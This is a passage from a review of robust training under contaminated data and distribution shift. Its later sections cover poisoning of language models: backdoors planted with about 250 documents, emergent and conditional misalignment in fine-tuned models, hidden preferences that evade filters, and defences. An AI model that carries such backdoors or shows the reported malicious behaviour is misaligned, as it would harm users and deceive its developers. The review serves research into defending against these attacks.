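Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, object that DORO's theorems describe the exact minimum of its risk, which its algorithm may never find. They also argue that CVaR is a poor starting point because it emphasises extreme cases. Following Blanchet and colleagues, they separate contamination before training from distribution shift after it.

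The opponent in their deployment model cannot make some cases more common. Instead, the opponent moves the cases' features by an average distance of at most ρ, which statisticians call a *Wasserstein-1* shift, and leaves the labels alone. A hospital sensor that reads slightly high would cause a shift of this kind. For a linear model with weights w, the worst-case loss is then

average clean loss + ρ·ζ·‖w‖

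where ζ is the most that the loss can change when the prediction changes by 1. The second term depends on the model's weights and not on the individual cases. Protection against this kind of shift therefore doesn't require extra weight for high-loss cases, and the conflict with trimming disappears.

The remaining problem is to minimise the average clean loss using corrupted data. Each training step needs a weighted average of the cases' features, so the method replaces the ordinary average with a robust one. An opponent may adversarially corrupt a fraction ε of the records, and the resulting worst-case loss is still within order

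σ·ζ·‖w*‖·√ε

of the best possible. Here w* is the best set of weights and σ² limits the variance of the clean features in every direction. Reducing contamination from 4% to 1% halves this error. The method needs roughly d/ε records for d features, or about 10,000 for 100 features and 1% contamination, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

The guarantee requires a convex loss that depends on the features only through a weighted sum. Logistic regression and behaviour cloning with a linear model and two actions qualify, but neural networks do not. For a policy, the theorem would limit the average loss per decision but not account for errors that build up over a run. A small ρ also gives little protection when a rare group of cases that differs greatly from the rest becomes common.

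### When some groups are harder to predict

A group can have a high loss because no model could predict it well. Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, show that DRO then concentrates on the noisiest group at the expense of the others. They propose minimising the largest regret, which is a model's loss on a distribution minus the lowest loss that any available model achieves there. In the maze experiments, using regret similarly kept the teacher away from impossible levels.

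In their example, a model predicts a coin toss with a single number f and pays the squared error, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0. The coin's probability of heads, μ, can be anything from ½ to 1. The expected loss is

(f − μ)² + μ(1 − μ)

The second term is noise that no prediction can remove. It is largest for a fair coin, so DRO prepares only for that coin:

| Prediction | Loss, fair coin | Loss, coin that always lands heads | Regret, fair coin | Regret, coin that always lands heads |
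|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRO: ½ | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Minimax regret: ¾ | 0.31 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Using regret should also help with random label errors. If many of a group's labels are random, even the best model has a high loss on that group, and regret subtracts that loss. Regret should not help with consistent errors, for the same reason as in the mazes with wrong rewards.

Minimax regret is not always the better choice. In another of their examples, one model has a loss of 0.5 on the first distribution and 0.9 on the second, another has just over 0.5 and exactly 0.4, and a third has 0 and 1. DRO picks the second model, which seems sensible. Minimax regret picks the first, because its loss is at most 0.5 above the lowest loss on each distribution, while the second model's is just over 0.5 above the lowest on the first distribution.

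The method also needs a list of possible deployment distributions and an estimate of the best achievable loss on each. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) applies the method to groups that have different tests recorded. Groups with more tests can have a lower best achievable loss even if they come from the same population, so comparing raw losses across groups would be misleading.

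### When the policy changes its own environment

In *performative* reinforcement learning, deploying a policy changes the environment. A recommendation system, for example, can change what its users like, which changes the data for the next round of training. A policy is *performatively stable* if it is the best response to the environment it creates. Another policy might create a better environment, so the stable policy isn't necessarily the best overall.

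Pollatos, Mandal and Radanovic (2025), in *On Corruption-Robustness in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, combine this kind of shift with Huber contamination of the rewards and next situations. Their method repeats four steps:

1. Deploy the current policy and record what happens.
2. Estimate the direction of improvement with a robust average. For each number, find the median of the recorded values, keep the fraction 1 − ε closest to it and average those.
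3. Compute a new policy, with a penalty for concentrating on a few situations and actions.
4. Mix in a little of every action, so that the next log covers them all.

If nine values are 1 and the tenth is corrupted to 100, the ordinary average is 10.9, but the robust average with ε = 10% is 1.

Retraining provably ends near a stable policy, at a distance that grows with √ε, apart from terms that do not depend on ε. This result assumes that a small change in the policy causes only a proportionally small change in the environment, and that less than half of each batch is corrupt. The method avoids the conflict between trimming and DRO because it collects new data after every shift and never has to prepare for an unseen distribution.

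The experiments used an eight-by-eight grid, where the reward in each cell depended on how often the policy visited it. With 1% of the records corrupted, larger false rewards made ordinary retraining swing more widely but barely affected the robust version. More frequent corruption affected both. Pollatos and colleagues plotted how much the policy changed between rounds, which shows whether retraining settles but not whether the policy earns much reward. Their penalty weight of 0.001 was far below what their theorem requires for a grid of this size.

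### Which methods have researchers tested on policies?

These grid tests are the clearest policy experiment that combines contamination with a shift, but they cover only the shift that the policy itself causes. Recent work on prediction covers more combinations. For example, *Distributionally Robust Federated Learning with Outlier Resilience* (2025) planted extreme values and shifted features in data from several sites, and its classifiers outperformed three existing robust methods.

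Chen, Berrett and colleagues (2026), in *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets*, use Huber's formula for deployment instead of training. They assume that a fraction ε of future cases could be anything, which makes the worst-case loss

(1 − ε)·average loss + ε·largest possible loss

The largest possible loss can be infinite, so the method learns a region that contains most of the data, applies the formula inside it and bounds the rest separately. One test is choosing how much stock to order, a simple one-step decision. The method is designed for bad cases in the future and does not remove errors from the training data.

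| Work | What it trains | Problem in the training data | Shift it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jo and colleagues | Image and text classifiers | Wrong labels | Rare groups become common |
| Kim and colleagues | Survival predictions | Outliers | Rare groups become common |
| Chen and colleagues | Stock orders, house-price predictions, text classifiers | None | Arbitrary new cases |
| Pollatos and colleagues | Policies on a grid | False rewards and next situations | Changes that the policy causes |

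Other work on policies focuses on one of the two problems. *Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning with Observational Data* (2026) studies how to learn whom to treat when the future population may differ from the recorded one. *Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption* (2025) addresses corruption in both a fixed dataset and the online training that follows.

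Ye and colleagues propose a single theoretical measure that covers both problems for policies. It multiplies the corruption in each recorded run by a number for how far deployment shifts away from that run. Errors can therefore count for more when the shift makes them more harmful, as it did with the wrong records for patients over 75 at the second hospital. But the measure is zero whenever the log is clean, no matter how large the shift, so it reflects how shift amplifies corruption but not the harm that shift does alone.

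Researchers have adapted DRO to direct preference optimisation for language models. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) accounts for errors and shifts in people's preferences but assumes that the prompts and answers are reliable. *TPO* (2026) accounts for changes in the mix of groups, the prompts and the preferences. It describes earlier methods as targeting either shift or noisy preferences.

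*Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that preference labels can be systematically wrong. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) considers only distributions close to the recorded one. If most raters rewarded flattery, the preferences the builders wanted may lie outside that set, and enlarging the set to include them would also admit many worse ones.

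## How much bad data does it take to change a language model, and which safeguards work?

The fraction of training data that is bad, written as ε in most theorems about contamination, predicts only some of the harm to a language model. A few hundred bad documents can teach a model a simple response to a secret phrase, however much clean data it also trains on. Broad changes in behaviour depend more on the share of bad examples. Adding good data reduces broad misbehaviour on ordinary prompts, but the misbehaviour can return when a prompt resembles the bad examples.

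### Backdoors depend on a number of documents

Language models first learn by predicting huge amounts of text, much of it from the web, in a stage called *pretraining*. Anyone can publish a page that ends up in this text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested how many malicious documents it takes to plant a backdoor meant to make a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. They trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on data that contained 100, 250 or 500 malicious documents.

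At every model size tested, 250 bad documents were enough to change the model and 100 were too few. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, because larger models normally train on more text. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. Halving or doubling the clean data for the two smaller sizes also made little difference.

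The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. How well the backdoor worked depended mainly on the number of bad examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

The number of bad examples needed to change a model varies with the behaviour and the training setup. *SilentCall* (2026) studied backdoors that make an agent use a tool without the user's knowledge, in 161 fine-tuning runs on the small model Qwen3-4B. No run with fewer than 750 bad examples produced a reliable backdoor, even when those examples made up 49% of the data. Reliable backdoors became common at about 1,000 examples. Near the threshold, the outcome depended on the random seed and could not be predicted from the training loss.

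Anthropic, which took part in the pretraining study, describes the planted behaviours as simple and low-stakes, and says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the pretraining backdoors would survive the later stages that turn a model into a chatbot. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) reported that a much more harmful backdoor survived later training on clean data when 0.1% of the pretraining data was bad, and that it was stronger in larger models. That is about 240 times as much bad text as the 250 documents contained. All of the paper's models were trained on the same amount of text, so the experiment does not show whether the required number of bad documents stays constant for harmful behaviour.

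### Broad misbehaviour depends on the share

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding answers that contained undisclosed security flaws. Afterwards, the model also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*, meaning that training on narrowly bad examples causes bad behaviour more broadly.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) found the same effect with wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. One model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when a user asked for quick ways to make money. Training on correct advice did not have this effect. A contaminated reward can also cause emergent misalignment, as happened in reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded wrong answers.

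Wang and colleagues looked for the cause by comparing GPT-4o's internal activations before and after fine-tuning. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, which breaks activations down into features that people can often interpret. One feature, which they called the "toxic persona", became more active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models reduced their misalignment. This suggests that the model fits the bad advice partly by adopting a malicious character learned in pretraining, much as a behaviour clone can infer from earlier errors that the actor is bad.

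When Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect advice in the training data, broad misalignment appeared once incorrect advice made up somewhere between 25% and 75% of the mix. The toxic persona feature was already more active when only 5% of the advice was incorrect, so it could serve as an early warning.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) found substantial dishonesty when only 1% to 5% of the training examples were bad, although dishonesty became less severe as the share fell. Wang and colleagues' result may differ because they counted only answers that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts, so an ordinary falsehood would not qualify.

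The share of bad data also matters for milder changes. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) planted preferences in language models, such as a fondness for Catholicism or the United Kingdom. Training on 2,000 bad and 3,000 clean examples worked about as well as training on 4,000 bad and 6,000 clean ones. Bad examples made up 40% of the data in both cases.

### Why clean data may not weaken a backdoor

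A reader commenting on the same researchers' blog post, *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, offers an explanation. Clean examples counteract a broad habit because they show the model how to behave on ordinary prompts. But they don't contain the trigger, so they don't teach the model what to do when it is present.

Suppose 250 bad documents contain a phrase that appears nowhere else. The contamination rate in that particular situation, as introduced in the first section, is 100% whether the dataset also contains a million clean documents or a hundred million. The model still has to see enough bad documents to learn what follows the phrase, which would explain why a minimum number is needed. A broad preference has no separate set of prompts like this, so clean data dilutes it. If 2,000 of 5,000 answers express the preference, adding 5,000 clean answers lowers its share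 from 40% to 20%.

One of Draganov and colleagues' experiments fits this explanation. Answers to open-ended requests, such as a request for a story, carried the preference more strongly than answers to factual questions. The preference hardly appeared when half of the training set was biased answers to open-ended requests and the other half was clean data, but it did appear when biased answers to factual questions replaced the clean data. These answers may have had little effect of their own, but unlike the clean data, they did not work against the preference.

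Training on clean data can also change how a model responds to prompts that contain a backdoor's trigger. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, then continued training on clean text. The backdoor slowly weakened, likely because the model uses many of the same parameters for prompts with and without the trigger.

Clean data can also make a backdoor harder to notice. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) trained a classifier of handwritten digits to label digits as 7 when a trigger was present. When all the training data were bad, the classifier labelled 83.5% of the digits from 0 to 4 as 7 even without the trigger. Adding clean digits removed these obvious errors and tied the behaviour to the trigger. Similarly, *SilentCall*'s agents showed the planted behaviour on at least 10% of prompts without the trigger when there were fewer clean examples than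 bad ones.

However, *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that a trigger can confine broad misalignment to prompts that contain it, even without any clean training data. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained only on bad medical advice with a trigger gave misaligned answers to 22.8% of prompts with the trigger and 0.0% of prompts without it. With the largest amount of clean data tested, the rates were 18.5% and 0.5%. It is unclear why clean data mattered so much less here than in *SilentCall* and *Homeopathic Learning*, but those studies each taught one fixed response, while this one taught a general tendency.

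A more direct test of the explanation would add training examples in which prompts containing the trigger get good answers. If the explanation is right, a modest number of these examples should weaken the backdoor much more than the same number of good answers to prompts without the trigger.

### Some bad examples do more harm than others

Measuring bad data by the number or share of bad examples assumes that all of them matter equally. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues tested this assumption in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (September 2026) by fine-tuning OLMo 3 7B, an open model, on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. About 45% of the resulting model's answers to 44 test questions were misaligned.

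They then estimated how much each training example had contributed. Their method compares the parameter change that an example causes with the change that would make misaligned answers more likely. It resembles CUPID, which scored robot demonstrations by their effect on success. To check the scores, they retrained the model on examples with high or low scores.

Training on one selection of 5% of the bad data, or about 300 examples, led to misaligned answers up to 60% of the time, while another selection of the same size led to only 20%. A random 5% did slightly more harm than the full dataset. Both consisted entirely of bad examples, so this result also suggests that the share of bad data matters more than the number of bad examples for broad misalignment. However, 1% of the data was too little to cause substantial misalignment.

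Paulo and colleagues could not explain why some examples were so influential. These examples tended to be overconfident and clearly wrong, but the correlation was only moderate. Wang and colleagues found that subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. The two findings may be compatible, because the first compares examples within a dataset and the second compares whole datasets.

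The influential examples also differed between models. On car advice, rankings of the examples by influence had correlations of 0.3 to 0.6 for most pairs of models, compared with 0.75 to 0.85 for training runs of the same model. On career and educational advice, some correlations between models were negative. A list of the worst examples for one model may therefore be of little use for another.

### Which models are susceptible?

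In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (May 2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code. Any fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training, so they compared each model with a copy trained on secure code. They called a model misaligned if its completions of 240 neutral sentences were significantly worse than the copy's. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion parameters) and Qwen3-235B (235 billion) met this standard in both training runs. Three others met it in one of the two.

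The training data mattered at least as much as the model. When Schreiber and Goldstein used reckless medical advice instead, all 12 models became misaligned. This is a less demanding test of emergent misalignment, because several of their test sentences concern harm and safety, which are close to the training data's subject. Paulo and colleagues found that every model they trained on bad advice became misaligned, including one with only a billion parameters.

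Larger models were more susceptible in Schreiber and Goldstein's tests, with a correlation of 0.67 between size and harm for code and 0.90 for medical advice. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, found no clear relationship with size in November 2026. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured how far each model moved from its original behaviour (0) towards the worst possible score (1):

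| Model | Parameters | Average shift |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 14 billion | 0.57 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 70 billion | 0.31 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 0.24 |
| Qwen3-32B | 32 billion | 0.20 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 31 billion | 0.08 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | 0.00 |

The remaining two models, both from the Gemma 3 family, had shifts of 0.22. None of the eight had more than 70 billion parameters, so the study did not cover the much larger models in which insecure code had a consistent effect. Each result comes from a single training run. Ministral's high score may partly reflect a general loss of ability. Qwen3.8-27B may have scored low because, with its unusual architecture, the fine-tuning method left large parts of the network unchanged.

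Domingues and colleagues measured eight kinds of misbehaviour separately, including deception, discrimination and flattery. Most earlier studies report a single misalignment rate, often based on just eight questions. That rate reflected the overall size of the change well but poorly indicated which kinds of misbehaviour had changed. Among 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one kind of misbehaviour. On average across the eight models, training on insecure code produced a misalignment rate of zero on the eight questions but raised the discrimination score by 0.18.

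This makes safeguards harder to judge. A safeguard that brings the single rate down to zero may have missed deception or discrimination.

### Adding good data

Diluting bad examples with good ones prevents broad misalignment, at least as measured by standard tests. Good examples can also help after a model has become misaligned. Wang and colleagues found that about 200 were enough to suppress the misalignment that insecure code had caused.

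*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, April 2026) showed that the usual tests for misalignment can mislead. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and helpful chat answers. On the usual questions, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the training examples were insecure code. The researchers then asked the same questions with an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, which made the prompts look more like the insecure code examples. With only 20% insecure code in training, the rate of misaligned answers was 22.3%.

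They call this *conditional misalignment*. Nobody planted a trigger, but a feature of the bad data came to act as one. The table compares ordinary prompts with prompts that resemble the bad data:

| Model and training | Ordinary prompts | Prompts resembling the bad data |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code mixed with good chat | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code followed by 10,000 good chat examples | Near 0% | 0.4% |
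| GPT-4o, 20% poisonous fish recipes mixed with safe recipes | 0% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching purposes | Near 0% | 7.1% |

The fish result comes from a single question, in which a user says they are bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip. The other figures are averages over several questions.

The explanation for backdoors fits the code results well. The good examples were chat, so they did little to lower the share of bad examples among prompts that looked like code. Raising the share of insecure code from 20% to 90% of the whole dataset increased GPT-4o's rate on code-like prompts only from 22.3% to 25.0%. GPT-4.1's rate rose more, from 31.2% to 43.3%.

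Good data worked much better as a second stage of training. After 10,000 good examples, the misalignment rate on code-like prompts was only 0.4%, though this was about ten times the rate on ordinary prompts. Most of the remaining misalignment came from two of the eight questions, so a short test could easily miss it.

Good examples that resemble the bad ones might remove more of the conditional misalignment than additional general chat would. A company that found insecure code in its data could add secure answers to similar coding requests. But it would have to know which feature the model had associated with the bad behaviour. The safe recipes in the fish experiment had the same form as the poisonous ones and differed only in containing no fish, yet the model still learned to misbehave in conversations about the sea.

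### Explaining the bad behaviour away

*Inoculation prompting* adds an instruction to the training examples that makes the bad behaviour expected. If the instruction asks for wrong answers, for instance, giving one is weaker evidence that the model is malicious. Developers leave the instruction out when they release the model. According to Dubiński and colleagues, Anthropic has used this method to train its production models.

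Including an instruction in training reduced misalignment on ordinary prompts in experiments, but the instruction became a trigger for it. In one test, researchers trained GPT-4.1 on data that led it to identify itself as Hitler in 31% of answers. Most of the models trained with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" did so in at most 1% of answers when they received no instruction. The rate was close to 100% when they received the training instruction. Even the opposite instruction, never to adopt unexpected characters, often brought the persona back.

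The wording of the training instruction made a large difference. With another instruction, the persona disappeared completely in every training run and came back only when the prompt closely resembled that instruction.

The method also worked better when the model learned from its own answers, as it does in reinforcement learning. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions, using an instruction that asked for them. When they later repeated this instruction with unrelated questions, the model gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time if it had trained on its own answers and 21.6% if it had trained on another model's. After training on its own answers, similar but harmless instructions no longer triggered any misalignment. Qwen3-32B did not reliably benefit from learning from its own answers. Including written reasoning in the training answers also reduced the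 problem but did not eliminate it.

### Stopping early and learning more slowly

Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models throughout training on insecure code. The models usually learned the task before they became broadly misaligned. In the seven runs with significant misalignment, the last safe copy had learned 93% of the task on average, and at least 90% in five of them. One DeepSeek-V3.1 run reached 93% after only 8 of the 40 training steps and became misaligned soon afterwards.

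For medical advice, early stopping could not prevent misalignment without a large loss of task performance. Misalignment appeared on average 39% of the way through training, and no safe copy had learned 90% of the task. Early stopping worked better for keeping these models truthful on other subjects, with four of the six cases analysed having a truthful copy that had learned at least 90% of the task.

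A lower learning rate, which makes each training update smaller, can help when a company does not allow access to copies of the model saved during training. Schreiber and Goldstein reduced GPT-4o's learning rate to 3% of the default, which removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance. They tried only one reduced rate, so another might work better.

The "task" in these percentages was writing insecure code, so the model still learned to do that, even though early stopping kept the bad behaviour from spreading to other subjects. To choose when to stop, the researchers also compared each model with a copy trained on secure code. A company that doesn't know which of its examples are bad would not have such a copy.

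Early stopping may also fail to prevent conditional misalignment. Under prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved about as badly as the fully trained one, but the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 behaved no worse than the copy trained on secure code.

### Removing bad examples

Removing only the most influential examples does little to reduce misalignment when many bad ones remain. When Paulo and colleagues removed the most influential 20% of examples, misalignment fell from 45% to 40%. Removing a random 20% had almost no effect, and removing the least influential 20% raised misalignment to almost 55%. The method also requires a model that has already become misaligned, because it calculates influence from that model's answers.

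A content filter can remove bad examples before training, and works well when they are easy to recognise. Paulo and colleagues tested WildGuard, a model that detects harmful content, on an equal mixture of good and bad advice. Given one example of each, it would rate the bad one as more harmful 99.98% of the time. But when a dataset contained only bad advice, removing the examples WildGuard rated most harmful did not significantly change misalignment.

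Some bad data can get past even a filter designed to catch that specific attack. Draganov and colleagues trained models on short, ordinary-looking answers that carried a hidden preference. They tested 11 defences that act on the dataset, and none consistently stopped the preference from spreading. For one defence, they gave a language model an exact description of the attack and its target, then removed every example the model flagged. For another, they had a different model paraphrase every answer. The same kinds of filter did stop standard attacks.

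They also trained a classifier to sort examples into five groups, four for different hidden preferences and one for clean data. It was right about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. So the examples contained some detectable information about the preference, but each contained too little for reliable filtering.

Most of these datasets consisted entirely of bad data, so the attack would probably be weaker in a realistic mixture. The effect also varied widely. After training on the data meant to instil a fondness for Ronald Reagan, Qwen3-14B named him as its favourite in 96% of answers and Gemma-4-12B in 6%.

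Tests of the finished model sometimes revealed the hidden preference, but they worked less well when the preference appeared only after a secret phrase. Draganov and colleagues recommend combining such tests with checks on the whole dataset and records of where the data came from. Those records would also let a builder limit how much data any one supplier provides. Such a limit could weaken a broad preference, but a supplier could still plant a backdoor that needs only 250 documents without exceeding it.
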